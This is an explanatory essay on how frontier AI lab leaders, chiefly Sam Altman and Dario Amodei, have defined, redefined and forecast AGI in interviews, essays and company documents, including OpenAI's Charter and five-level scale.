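# How the leaders of frontier AI labs have defined and redefined AGI in interviews

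## What does "AGI" mean, and what must be fixed before a date for it means anything?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI with broad ability at roughly the human level or above, unlike programs that only do one thing, such as play chess or filter spam. There is no agreed test for it. The term still matters because the heads of the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, have spent years telling interviewers when AGI will arrive. Sam Altman runs OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded and which makes the Claude models. Demis Hassabis runs Google DeepMind, whose Go program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016.

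In late August 2026, Altman spoke to TIME for Alex Heath's *Inside OpenAI's Reboot* (2026). Huxiu's Chinese essay *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026) reports that he said OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI before the end of the year. Within days, he called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and "like an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, as the blogger Hermes reported in *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (2026).

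Altman did not strictly contradict himself, since a person can think a word is badly defined and still predict that he will soon use it. But as reported, he did not specify any task the system will do or any score it will reach. He predicted only that he would be willing to call a system AGI, and people outside OpenAI may have no way to examine that system. Huxiu reports that at about the same time Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way to AGI, although nobody had defined the end point.

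### Where the term came from

The earliest known use of the term is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud worried that self-replicating factories and advanced AI would upset the balance between the great powers, and he needed a name for AI that could run a war economy unattended. He meant systems that match or exceed the brain in complexity and speed, can acquire general knowledge and reason with it, and could take over from a human mind in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". They did not have to be conscious or built like the brain. He cared whether they could replace people in tasks such as running a mine, flying an aeroplane or planning a battle. He thought a machine with human-level intelligence would probably surpass people straight away, because it would never tire and its owners could copy it without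 twenty years of schooling.

Hardly anyone noticed Gubrud's paper, and a different group later came up with the phrase independently. Around 2002 the AI researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on broadly capable AI with the working title "Real AI", which Goertzel thought too controversial. As Goertzel recalls in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, he emailed friends for alternatives, and Shane Legg, who had once worked for him, suggested "artificial general intelligence". The futurist Ray Kurzweil already used "strong AI" for nearly the same thing, but Goertzel saw two problems with that term. It implied that existing systems were "weak", which was a poor description of a chess computer like Deep Blue, and philosophers already used it for the thesis that a machine which behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel dates the book's publication to 2005, though IBM's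 *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* dates his popularising of the term to 2007. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years after choosing the title.

Goertzel had doubts about his own term too. He pointed out that no real intelligence is totally general and that nobody has a clear idea of what "intelligence" means. Legg and a co-author once collected more than seventy definitions of it.

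For these people, AGI was more a shared ambition than a specification. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, describes a small community that still wanted to build thinking machines when much of the field found the idea slightly mad. Some of that embarrassment remained in August 2010, when Hassabis, who founded DeepMind with Legg and others, gave a talk in San Francisco. According to a profile on the website of SPE, the Society of Petroleum Engineers, he hesitated on stage before saying “AGI”. Eight years later, OpenAI used the term in its statement of principles, the Charter, which The Next Web's *The AI company Elon Musk co-founded intends to create machines* reported as new on 10 April 2018.

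### The Charter's definition, word by word

In OpenAI's Charter, AGI means "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Much like Gubrud's, this economic definition concerns what a system can do in place of a paid person and leaves aside how the system thinks. The Charter also promises that if a safety-conscious rival comes close to AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing and help. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", so a forecast about AGI could in principle oblige OpenAI to keep that promise.

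"Highly autonomous" rules out a tool that needs a person at every step, but it is unclear how much more autonomy a system needs. The number of minutes it runs without help is a poor measure. Huxiu describes a demonstration in which OpenAI gave two models the same job, building a website for someone who was changing careers. The older model worked in silence for thirteen minutes and delivered a site. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, stopped after twenty seconds to ask which industry the person was moving into. The older model was more autonomous by that measure, but most people would rather employ the newer one.

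"Outperform" means do better than, which is a stricter requirement than Gubrud's "rival or surpass", but "better" could refer to quality, speed, or cost. Goertzel told Musser that Astra only did things for him that he could do on his own, though it did them faster. An employer who pays by the hour might well call that outperforming him, but someone waiting for original ideas would not. "Humans" is also ambiguous. The typical adult cannot perform surgery at all, so outperforming humans at surgery is trivial unless the comparison is with surgeons, in which case it is very hard.

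"Most" presumably means more than half, but one could count occupations, tasks, hours or wages, and the answers can differ. Suppose AI outperforms people only at office work, which takes up 40% of working hours but earns 60% of wages. AI would then outperform people at most work if work is measured by wages, but not if it is measured by hours.

"Economically valuable" work excludes unpaid work, such as raising one's own children, but includes plumbing, nursing and fruit picking. Read literally, the Charter's definition requires AGI either to work through robots or to outperform humans at enough other work to qualify without them. OpenAI also did not say which year's economy it meant. When software does a task for almost nothing, the price of the task falls and people move into other work, which then makes up more of what the economy pays for. The target therefore moves away as AI succeeds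 if it is measured against the current economy, but stays fixed if it is measured against the economy of 2018.

*The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) argues that definitions of AGI vary mainly in ways that suit the finances of the people trying to build it, or the mystique of fringe ideologies. That may be so, but loose definitions alone don't prove it, because any definition short enough to say in an interview will leave a good deal open, whoever wrote it.

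### The choices inside every definition

At least eight questions need to be settled before a definition of AGI can be used to decide which systems qualify. The Charter answers most of them only partly and leaves out the rest.

| Choice | An easier bar | A harder bar | The Charter's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth of tasks | Many kinds of written task | Everything a human mind can do | "most economically valuable work" |
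| Level of performance | As good as people | Far better than people | "outperform" |
| Which humans | A typical adult | The best expert in each field | "humans" |
| Autonomy | A person checks each step | Long projects with no supervision | "highly autonomous" |
| Reliability | Success half the time | Success nearly every time | Nothing |
| Physical work | Computer work only | Manual work as well | "work", with no exception |
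| One system or several | A set of specialised programs | One system that does it all | "systems" |
| Internal or released | A prototype inside the lab | A product that outsiders can test | Nothing |

People confuse breadth with level more often than any other pair of choices. Musser separates them by noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Someone who cares only about breadth can therefore hold that AGI arrived years ago, and someone who takes "AGI" to mean "smarter than all of us" will find that absurd, even if they agree on all the facts. Levels of AGI, a DeepMind scheme, puts breadth and level on separate axes for this reason. The table's eight choices also leave out how a system learns. Joscha Bach, another of the early AGI researchers, told Musser that a truly intelligent system should not have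 to take in the entire internet.

The choice between one system and several can change the result of a test. Huxiu reports that scores on the same set of problems could differ by 37 percentage points depending on the interface through which the model worked. For the purpose of a threshold, a bare model and the same model with better software around it are therefore two different candidates.

Reliability is the clearest example of how a single choice can determine whether a model meets a condition for AGI. According to Huxiu, GPT-6 Astra can work independently for 12 hours at a 50% success rate, but for only 70 minutes at 80%. If a definition requires AGI to, among other things, get through an eight-hour working day alone, Astra meets that condition at 50% reliability but not at 80%.

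The choice of reliability level also changes forecast dates. Twelve hours, the task length at 50% reliability, is about ten times seventy minutes, the length at 80%. That is a little over three doublings (log₂ 10.3 ≈ 3.4). Suppose the length of independent work doubles every six months, a round number picked for the arithmetic, and the ratio between the two lengths stays constant. Models will then reach any given task length at 80% reliability about twenty months later than at 50%. Two forecasters could therefore agree on everything about the pace of AI and still name dates almost two years apart, because one requires 50% reliability and the other 80%.

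The last row of the table matters especially for Altman's forecast. A lab has its models for some time before it sells them, so AGI would exist before it became available. If the forecast is about an internal system, only OpenAI, which made the forecast, could say that it came true.

### Four ways for a statement to change

When a leader says something new about AGI, one of four things may have happened, and they call for quite different reactions.

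The speaker may have picked a new word for the same threshold. Kurzweil's "strong AI" and Goertzel's "AGI" are an early example, because Goertzel thought the two meant nearly the same thing. Amodei's preference for "powerful AI" looks like another, though whether his threshold stayed the same needs checking. Only the vocabulary has changed if no system we can imagine would qualify under one statement but not the other.

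A lab may also keep the term "AGI" but change the threshold, which is harder to notice because the headline doesn't show the change. OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* restated the company's mission in almost the same words as its Charter, but defined AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". This definition drops the Charter's requirements for autonomy and for performance at economically valuable work. A brilliant adviser that only answers questions could qualify under the post but would fail under the Charter. A fleet of competent, tireless office agents that aren't generally smarter than humans might qualify under the Charter but fail under the post.

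Some speakers decline to define the term. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, has said that he has no "one-sentence, pithy definition" of AGI, as Hanna and Bender note, and Altman went further in his podcast remark and dismissed the word itself. Omitting a definition is a weaker case than refusing to give one. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) repeated OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone without saying what AGI was, and he used the term twice, compared with twelve times in the Charter. That is suggestive, but he did not withdraw the old definition, and a short statement of values may have had no room for one. An outright refusal, however, leaves no way to check a speaker's date for AGI, whether the speaker gave it before or after refusing.

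Finally, a speaker can keep the definition and change the forecast. Someone who used the Charter's wording, read it the same way each time, and moved their date from 2035 to 2030 would be reporting a change of mind about AI. Most listeners assume this has happened whenever a date moves, and it is the only one of the four kinds of change that gives them new information about the technology.

A single answer can change both the definition of AGI and its forecast date. Suppose a lab leader says in 2023 that AGI will come in 2033, then says in 2026 that it will come in 2028 and mentions that only work done at a computer counts. The forecast is now five years earlier, perhaps because research went faster than the leader expected, or perhaps because the first forecast allowed five years for robots, which the new definition doesn't require.

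## How has Sam Altman's use of "AGI" changed?

Altman has moved the threshold for AGI both down and up, changed his forecast and declined to define the term, sometimes within a single week. The clearest evidence that his threshold moved is that he suggested in December 2025 that AGI had already arrived, then told TIME in August 2026 that OpenAI was not quite there. OpenAI's models improved between those dates, so his answer could not have changed from yes to no if the threshold had stayed fixed.

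These are his main statements in order. "Threshold" in the last column means that he kept the word but changed what would count.

| Date | Occasion | What would count as AGI | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Magazine profile | A median human you could hire | Threshold: lower than OpenAI's "generally smarter than humans" |
| October 2023 | Stage talk | Not stated | None: he says other people moved the threshold |
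| March 2024 | Lex Fridman's podcast | Not stated | Refusal to define |
| July 2024 | OpenAI's five levels | Any level, depending on whom you ask | Refusal, with a scale instead |
| December 2024 | DealBook conference | Something that matters "much less" | Threshold: probably lower. New word for the old stakes: superintelligence |
| January 2025 | Bloomberg and "Reflections" | AGI as OpenAI "traditionally" understood it | Forecast: probably by January 2029 |
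| August 2025 | GPT-5 launch and CNBC | A model that keeps learning after release | Threshold: higher. Then refusal |
| September 2025 | Talk with David Deutsch | Solving quantum gravity | Threshold: much higher |
| December 2025 | Big Technology Podcast | Roughly the models of the day | Threshold: lower |
| Early 2026 | Forbes profile | Existing models, then something many breakthroughs away | Threshold: down, then up within days |
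| July 2026 | Invest Like the Best | Something slightly better than GPT-5.6 | Forecast: very close |
| 26 August 2026 | TIME | Not stated | Forecast: by the end of 2026 |
| About 1 September 2026 | Podcast, probably Sources | Not stated | Refusal |

### The co-worker and the chatbot

In his simplest definition, Altman called AGI "the equivalent of a median human that you could hire as a coworker", according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Under Fire For Comparing Capabilities Of AGI To Median Human*. IBTimes UK credited the quote to The New Yorker, but the profile it came from seems to have run in New York magazine. Altman may have used the comparison as early as 2022. Binance traces it to an interview that year with the podcaster Lex Fridman, but this is doubtful because Altman's first episode with Fridman came out in March 2023.

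A median human is a low standard compared with OpenAI's phrase from earlier in 2023, "generally smarter than humans", since about half of all people are at least as capable as the median. The standard is somewhat higher than it looks, because Binance's examples of work for such a system range from coding to practising medicine, and the median person can do neither. The comparison makes sense only if the system can learn a job after being hired, as a new colleague would.

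A few weeks later, Altman said that other people kept moving the threshold. The Decoder reported him saying that "a lot of people" would have considered models like GPT-4 to be AGI ten years earlier, but that people now saw a "nice little chatbot". The Decoder links this to the "AI effect", the habit of no longer counting something as AI once it works. "I think it's great that the goalposts keep getting moved," Altman said, though he thought people would have to agree on a definition within ten years, if not sooner.

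Altman probably made these remarks on 17 October 2023, when he appeared on stage with Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer (Fortune, 2023). The Decoder also quotes Murati, and the Lifeboat Foundation (2023) reposted part of the article that month.

Altman may be right that other people had moved the goalposts, though this is hard to test because nobody could show GPT-4 to people in 2013. But GPT-4 did not meet the standard he had just used himself, because no employer could have hired it in place of a median colleague and left it to learn the job.

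In March 2024 Altman stopped accepting the question of when humanity would build AGI. He told Lex Fridman that it was badly formed because people mean such different things by the word, and said it made more sense to ask when systems would be able to do some particular thing (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Sam Altman*). He still forecast "quite capable" systems by the end of the decade and possibly sooner. That forecast is hard to falsify, since many people would have called GPT-4 quite capable already.

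### OpenAI's five levels

Four months later OpenAI had a scale to use in place of the question. The company showed it to staff at an all-hands meeting, as Fortune (2024) reported in July, following Bloomberg. The levels are:

1. Chatbots, which can hold a conversation. OpenAI put the products of mid-2024 here.
2. Reasoners, which solve problems about as well as people do. Tom's Guide's *Sam Altman claims AGI is coming in 2025* gives OpenAI's o1 model as an early example.
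3. Agents, which take actions on a user's behalf instead of only answering. An early version of Claude that could operate a computer is one of the examples in Tom's Guide.
4. Innovators, which help to invent things and add to human knowledge.
5. Organisations, meaning AI that can do all the work of an organisation without people.

Altman explained why he preferred the scale in a Bloomberg interview of 5 January 2025. He said that "AGI" had "become a very sloppy term", according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman: OpenAI's New Model Passes AGI Threshold*, and that "you can find people that would call each of those AGI", referring to the five levels. He hoped the levels would show more specifically how far the technology had come. Two people who disagree about whether an agent is AGI can still agree that it is an agent, so a lab tells them more by reporting that it has reached Level 3 (agents) than by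 reporting that it is close to AGI.

Altman was describing a very wide range. An AI equivalent to a median co-worker would be at about Level 3, since it has to solve ordinary problems and act on the answers but doesn't have to invent anything. Tom's Guide, however, puts "AGI" beside Level 5. Someone who hears that AGI is near could expect either an AI that does a colleague's job or one that runs a whole company without staff.

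The scale has its own problems. Each step tests something different (conversation, problem-solving, action, originality, running something large), so a model need not reach them in order. It could help to prove a theorem, which is Level 4 work, and still fail to book a holiday correctly, which is Level 3. "About as well as people" at Level 2 leaves open which people. The scale also replaces one yes-or-no question with five, although each is narrower.

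Altman has occasionally used the levels to make forecasts that anyone could check. Windows Central's *Sam Altman lays out bold vision for AGI* reports his view that AI could not yet run a multibillion-dollar company by itself, and that the first billion-dollar company run entirely by agents was probably years away. This is in effect a forecast about Level 5. In the same interview, he admitted that AGI was a fuzzy concept and that he had several definitions of it.

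### Sooner, and less important

At the DealBook conference in December 2024, Altman said that AGI would arrive sooner than most people thought and would "matter much less". Heath, in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, contrasted this with OpenAI's claim, nearly two years earlier, that AGI could "elevate humanity". Altman now expected the larger effects to come later, with superintelligence.

Heath's headline may be a little unfair, because Altman could have kept the same threshold for AGI while changing his mind about how reaching it would affect society. In remarks that Windows Central reported, he had used the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation, to distinguish a system's ability from its effect on society. He said that five years earlier people would have said computers would not pass the test, but that computers then passed it and society hardly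 changed. He expected that in five years people would say that "the AGI moment came and went".

Still, Heath was probably right. If AGI meant AI generally smarter than humans, it would be odd for most of its consequences to come only with a later kind of AI. Altman's remarks make more sense if "AGI" had come to mean something closer to the competent colleague, and "superintelligence" had taken over its old meaning. A listener who compared his 2023 and 2024 forecasts without noticing this would have concluded that he had become more optimistic about the pace of research, when some of the difference came from the easier target.

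In January 2025, TIME reported that Altman had told Bloomberg AGI would "probably get developed" during Donald Trump's term, which ends in January 2029. In a blog post called "Reflections", published at about the same time, he wrote that OpenAI was confident it knew how to build AGI "as we have traditionally understood it", and that in 2025 the first AI agents might "join the workforce". He did not say which definition he meant. By then OpenAI had used the Charter's definition and "generally smarter than humans", and Altman had added one based on the median co-worker. Because he mentioned the workforce, he may have meant the last of these.

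Later that month, a rumour spread on X that OpenAI had secretly built AGI, and Altman told people to calm down (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations*). He had just called the term sloppy, but he evidently thought it clear enough to deny that OpenAI had built AGI.

### GPT-5 and what it lacked

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman called it "clearly a model that is generally intelligent" but said it was not AGI because it did not keep learning after release, an ability that "feels like it should be part of an AGI", according to The Star's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates* (2025). A model of this kind can use the information it is given during a conversation, but its training ends before release, so what it learns in one conversation does not carry over to the next.

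This looks like a new requirement, since neither the Charter nor OpenAI's 2023 post contains it. But it is arguably implicit in the comparison with a co-worker, because people expect a new colleague to learn. If so, Altman was only stating something he had always assumed. He raised it himself, at the launch of a product he was otherwise praising.

That same week he told CNBC that AGI was "not a super useful term", as Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025) reported. He said that companies and individuals define it differently, a point Android Headlines also reported. He also argued that if AGI means AI that can do a large share of the world's work, the target keeps changing because the nature of work does.

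Altman's point about the Charter's definition holds as long as the definition doesn't specify which year's economy it refers to. But OpenAI wrote that definition, and Altman could have proposed a year at any time.

In September he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do", according to Fortune (2025). He also said he could imagine AI doing 30% to 40% of the tasks in the economy. That would be an enormous change, but 40% is less than the "most" in the Charter's definition, so it could happen without AGI in that sense.

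On 24 September Altman discussed a much harder test with David Deutsch, a physicist who doubts that language models are on the way to AGI. SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI* describes the test as whether an AI could solve quantum gravity, the problem of reconciling quantum theory with Einstein's account of gravity. No human has solved it in about a century, so an AI could be an excellent colleague in any office and still fail. Passing the test might persuade Deutsch, but the test can't show when AI reaches the level of ordinary people.

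By OpenAI's developer conference that autumn, Altman was listing the terms together. He said in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay and the AI Buildout* that OpenAI was trying to build "very capable AI, AGI, superintelligence".

### "Whooshed by"

In December 2025, Altman told the Big Technology Podcast that AGI was under-defined and suggested that it had perhaps already "whooshed by". Windows Central noted that he had used the same image in 2024, but then to predict that AGI would pass quietly. On the podcast, he did not name a model that had reached AGI or a test that it had passed.

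He also had a replacement goal, superintelligence. His "candidate definition" of it was a system that does a better job than any person can, "even with the assistance of AI", as President of the United States, chief executive of a major company or the scientist in charge of a very large lab.

Because of its last six words, Altman's definition of superintelligence requires an AI to do better alone than a human leader does with the best AI adviser. Chess reached that stage some years after computers began to beat the best human players. Until then, a person working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, but later the person only got in the way. Altman had set a slightly lower bar in August, when he told the YouTuber Cleo Abram that superintelligence would be a system better at AI research than OpenAI's whole research team and better at running OpenAI than he was (transcribed in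 The Singju Post, 2025).

The December definition is more specific than anything else Altman has said about AGI, but it is impractical to test, because nobody is going to make an AI President. The standard also rises by design, because the people AI is compared with get better tools as AI improves. Altman had complained about the same problem in August, when he said a definition based on work would never stay still.

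Altman was also still using the term "AGI" that month. In his post for OpenAI's tenth anniversary, he wrote that the company's mission was still to ensure that AGI benefits everyone and that "a lot of work" remained. This is an odd way to describe a milestone he had supposedly already passed, although the two claims are compatible, since a company could build AGI before making it benefit everyone.

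### Built, nearly built and irrelevant

Early in 2026 Altman went further, telling Forbes, "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it." A few days later he said he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one", and that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but probably no big one. *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI*, an item in The Verge, quotes both remarks. The first remark was hedged, but even "very close" is hard to reconcile with needing a lot of breakthroughs, including medium-sized ones. The remarks were only days apart, so a change in the technology cannot explain the difference.

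Later that year, Altman spoke more cautiously about the present and more boldly about the near future. Tech Newsday's *Sam Altman says world "not prepared" as AGI feels close* reports him saying that AGI felt close, that the world was not prepared, and that by the end of 2028 data centres might hold more of the world's intellectual capacity than everything outside them. In July he told the podcast Invest Like the Best that AGI was very close and that GPT-5.6, OpenAI's model at the time, was near the threshold. This comes from a Chinese summary by 龙, *Altman复盘OpenAI最艰难一年*, so his exact words may have been different.

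In the July interview, he also said he expected robots to have their ChatGPT moment, when the public takes them up in large numbers, in two to three years. If AGI was very close and useful robots were still years off, then his AGI did not need to do physical work. That fits the colleague at a computer, but it fits the Charter only if work done at a computer makes up "most" work.

On 26 August, Altman told TIME that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. This was consistent with what he had said in July. Both times he described AGI as near but not yet here, and he may well have had the same threshold in mind, so this time listeners had some reason to treat the new date as news about the technology rather than a change in his definition.

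About six days later, Altman dismissed AGI as "an irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast, according to Hermes, an AI-written blog that draws on The Guardian. Hermes does not name the podcast, but it was probably Sources, which Alex Heath, who wrote the TIME article, had just launched. Sources' *Trailer* announced an interview with Altman for Tuesday 1 September that would cover "the path to AGI". Hermes's headline dates the remark to two days before the launch of GPT-6 Astra on Thursday 3 September, which is also 1 September. If the podcast was Sources, Altman gave the forecast and the dismissal to the same journalist within a week.

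Siegler (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, closed a press briefing before the launch with "Welcome to the AGI era". Earlier in the briefing, Brockman had described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Altman had also used the word "spiritual" when he took back his remark to Forbes.

Altman himself talked mostly about capability that week. The day after the podcast, he told Axios (2026) that the next generation of models would be "sobering for everybody". In *Why Sam Altman is against a single superintelligence* (Cheeky Pint, 2026), an interview published on 29 October, he and the host, John Collison, discussed software vulnerabilities, how to contain superhuman models, and OpenAI's work on mathematical problems such as Navier–Stokes. None of the episode's eleven chapter titles mentions AGI. The headline concerns whether there should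 be one superintelligence or many, a question about who holds power that doesn't define superintelligence.

### Who moved the threshold?

In 2023, Altman said the definition of AGI shifts because observers raise the bar whenever a model meets it. In 2025, he said it shifts because the work it refers to changes. Both happen, but neither explains most of the changes in what he has said.

François Chollet did not raise his standard for AGI when OpenAI's o3 model did well on his benchmark, although he is the critic who could most plausibly be accused of moving the goalposts. He created ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles meant to test reasoning on unfamiliar problems. In December 2024, o3 did so well on it that some people asked whether the model was AGI. Chollet said no, Fortune (2024) reported, because there were still a "fair number" of simple tasks that o3 could not do. He could have made the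 same objection to any earlier model, since they also failed at tasks that people find easy. A month later, Altman also denied that OpenAI had built AGI.

Altman was trying to satisfy a sceptic when he spoke with Deutsch, so that very high bar can fairly be attributed in part to his audience. His other changes are harder to attribute to anyone else. He added continuous learning to his definition in August 2025, and in December he proposed treating AGI as already past. He told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI, then withdrew the claim within days. The slow change in what people do for a living can't explain so quick a reversal, though it may explain some of the drift over ten years.

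In 2023, Altman described AGI as the equivalent of a median human you could hire. In September 2026, he said that, with Astra, anyone who wants a company has "genius-level employees in every area of expertise", according to The Next Web's *Altman sells startup optimism days after warning of 'sobering' AI*. That description would make Astra AGI by the 2023 standard, since an employee who is a genius at everything is better than a median one. Yet less than two weeks earlier, with Astra about to launch, he had told TIME that OpenAI had not quite reached AGI.

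Altman's statements could be reconciled in two ways. Astra might have genius-level ability but still be unable to learn on the job, in which case it fails the condition he added in 2025. Or he might have been exaggerating to encourage people to start companies. His examples were modest, such as somebody who sold a piece of software to 50 people for around $500 a month each, or about $25,000 a month in total. That is a good business for one person, but it does not require genius in every field. If neither explanation holds, he raised the threshold between 2023 and 2026 without critics forcing him to.

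### A preference for a scale

On a more charitable reading, Altman may never have cared much where AGI begins, because he thinks of AI as a curve that keeps rising, and interviewers keep asking him to mark a point on it. He told Fridman in March 2024 that it was better to ask about particular abilities. The five levels followed in July, and he defended them to Bloomberg the next January for the same reason. On CNBC he said that what mattered was the continuing growth in what models can do. Someone with this view would give inconsistent answers if repeatedly asked for a yes or no, because a gradual rise has no clear point at which AI becomes AGI.

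Altman's complaints about the word have been consistent for two and a half years, so they can't be an excuse he invented in 2026. They explain a lot about how he uses it, but not why he keeps bringing it up himself. He told TIME that OpenAI would have AGI by the end of the year, which is a yes-or-no forecast with a deadline, when he could have named a level or an ability instead. His phrase "whooshed by" also implies a specific point, which a smooth curve doesn't have. He also set a threshold for superintelligence after declining to set one for AGI.

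OpenAI has also used the word in recruiting and sales. When Bloomberg asked how the company had recruited so many top researchers in its early days, often for less money than its rivals offered, Altman answered, "The pitch was just come build AGI." He explained in Bloomberg's *Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years, Elon Musk and AI Under Trump* (2025) that the idea was heretical enough at the time to put off 99% of people and leave the most original ones. Later, OpenAI's head of sales called her team "AGI Sherpas", according to Fortune (2025). When Altman calls AGI a marketing term, he is describing how his own company used it. He put the term in the mission statement again in April 2026, four months before he called it irrelevant.

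Altman does sometimes talk as if he believed only in the curve. Tech Newsday reports that he has set OpenAI two goals. By September 2026 it should have an "intern-level" research assistant, and by March 2028 an AI that can do research entirely by itself. "Intern-level" is vague, and OpenAI would presumably judge whether it had met either goal. But each goal specifies both a job and a date, unlike any of the AGI forecasts in the table.

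## Why does Dario Amodei say "powerful AI" instead?

Dario Amodei says "powerful AI" because he thinks "AGI" is imprecise and has picked up too much science fiction and hype. *Machines of Loving Grace*, his October 2024 essay about the good that AI could do, defines the term with a list of properties that is more detailed than any definition of AGI Altman has given. In interviews, though, Amodei often uses shorter phrases, which don't all describe the same system.

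These are his main dated statements from August 2023 to February 2026.

| Date | Occasion | What he described | Forecast and confidence | Property list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | Dwarkesh Patel's podcast | A model that passes for a well-educated person for an hour | "Could" come in two or three years | Not yet written |
| October 2024 | First essay | Powerful AI | As early as 2026, possibly much later | Full |
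| Late 2024 | Bloomberg | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest; he would bet on this decade | Shortened |
| 21 January 2025 | Wall Street Journal, Davos | AI better than almost all humans at almost everything | Perhaps 2027, perhaps later | Replaced by looser wording |
| July 2025 | Big Technology Podcast | Continued exponential progress | 20–25% chance that it stops within two years | Replaced by a trend |
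| 26 January 2026 | Second essay | Powerful AI | "Decent chance" in one to two years, "very strong chance" in the next few | Full, with looser wording beside it |
| February 2026 | Patel's podcast | A "country of geniuses" | 90% within ten years; a 50/50 hunch of one to three | Shortened to the phrase |

### "It depends on the thresholds"

In an August 2023 podcast interview, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*, Dwarkesh Patel asked when AI would reach "something kind of human level". Amodei answered that it depended on the threshold. He said a model that seemed "like a generally well educated human" even after an hour's conversation could arrive in two or three years. He thought the main thing that could prevent it was a deliberate slowdown for safety by the companies or governments.

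He immediately distinguished this from other thresholds, saying a model might pass for an educated person before it could threaten humanity's existence or take over most AI research, and before it seriously changed the economy. When Patel asked why, Amodei gave two reasons. A model that speeds up research has to help the thousand or so people who are best at it, so beating the average person at everything isn't enough. Companies also need time to fit even a capable model into their work. Still, he suspected that AI would cross all these thresholds within a few years.

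Amodei also told Patel that he no longer saw intelligence as a single scale on which Einstein sits just above the village idiot. He said models were perhaps already superhuman at writing a page without the letter E, yet made dumb mistakes in fairly simple proofs. If he is right, AI reaches human level at different times for different skills, not on a single date. Patel used the word "AGI" in one question and asked for a date ten minutes later, and Amodei answered both questions without using the word.

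In their second interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel told Amodei that he had been right about the hour-long conversation. But Patel felt unsatisfied because he had imagined a different threshold, expecting such a system to automate large parts of white-collar work. Amodei had warned him in 2023 that it might not.

### Six properties and a slogan

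The 2024 essay is about the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so Amodei needed to say what would start the clock. His definition has six parts:

1. **Ability.** The system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, such as biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from nothing.
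2. **Interfaces.** It can use everything available to a person who works remotely, including video, a mouse and keyboard, and the internet. It can order materials or direct an experiment, and it does all this with more skill than the most capable humans.
3. **Autonomy.** It can go away and work on a task for hours, days or weeks, and it asks for clarification when it needs to, as a smart employee would.
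4. **No body.** It exists only on computers, but it can operate robots and laboratory equipment through them.
5. **Copies and speed.** The computers that trained it can run millions of copies, and it takes in information and acts at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.
6. **Cooperation.** The copies can work on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with some of them specially trained for particular jobs.

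Amodei summarised all this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". "Geniuses" refers to the ability, "datacenter" to the lack of a body, and "country" to the number of copies and the way they work together. The number matters a good deal to his argument, because one million copies at ten times human speed would do as much thinking as ten million people, and he expects several million.

Amodei did not expect powerful AI to transform the world overnight. Cells grow at their own pace, clinical trials take years, and greater intelligence would not give particle physicists the data they lack. He therefore defined powerful AI by what it can do and treated its effects on the world separately. Altman has often mixed the two when discussing AGI, as when he said that it would arrive soon and matter less than people thought.

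Amodei's list settles most of the eight choices that any definition of AGI involves. He specifies the breadth of tasks, the level of performance, which humans to compare the system with, and how autonomous it must be. He describes a system without a body and allows it to consist of several interacting models. He doesn't specify how reliable it must be, or whether a model that exists only inside a lab would count.

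Two of the properties also set inconsistent standards. The first requires the system to beat a laureate in "most" fields, but the second requires it to beat the best humans at everything a person can do through a computer. A model that was a better chemist than any human but only a decent film editor could meet the first standard but not the second. Read literally, the second property comes close to what other people call superintelligence.

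### Two complaints about "AGI"

In a footnote to the essay, Amodei called AGI "an imprecise term that has gathered a lot of sci-fi baggage and hype". He suggested "powerful AI" or "Expert-Level Science and Engineering" instead. In the main text, he objected to company leaders who talk about the post-AGI world like prophets leading their people to salvation. He thought a science-fiction tone made people take the claims less seriously and brought in unstated assumptions about what sort of future is desirable.

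Imprecision and tone are separate problems, and only tone requires a new name. Amodei could have fixed the imprecision by keeping "AGI" and defining it with his list. Krohn (2024) made roughly this argument in *The Anthropic CEO's Techno-Utopia* within weeks of the essay. He likes the term "AGI" when someone defines it well, as he thinks Google DeepMind has.

"Powerful AI" is a plainer name than "AGI", but it tells listeners little, since many people would call the models of 2024 powerful. Most of the meaning has come from Amodei's slogan, a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", which is easier to picture than "AGI" but also sounds like science fiction.

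### Looser wording

In the essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but might also take much longer. Soon afterward, he similarly told Bloomberg that 2026 was the earliest date but not necessarily the most likely one. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he could imagine obstacles that delayed it for 100 years, but he would "certainly bet in favor of this decade".

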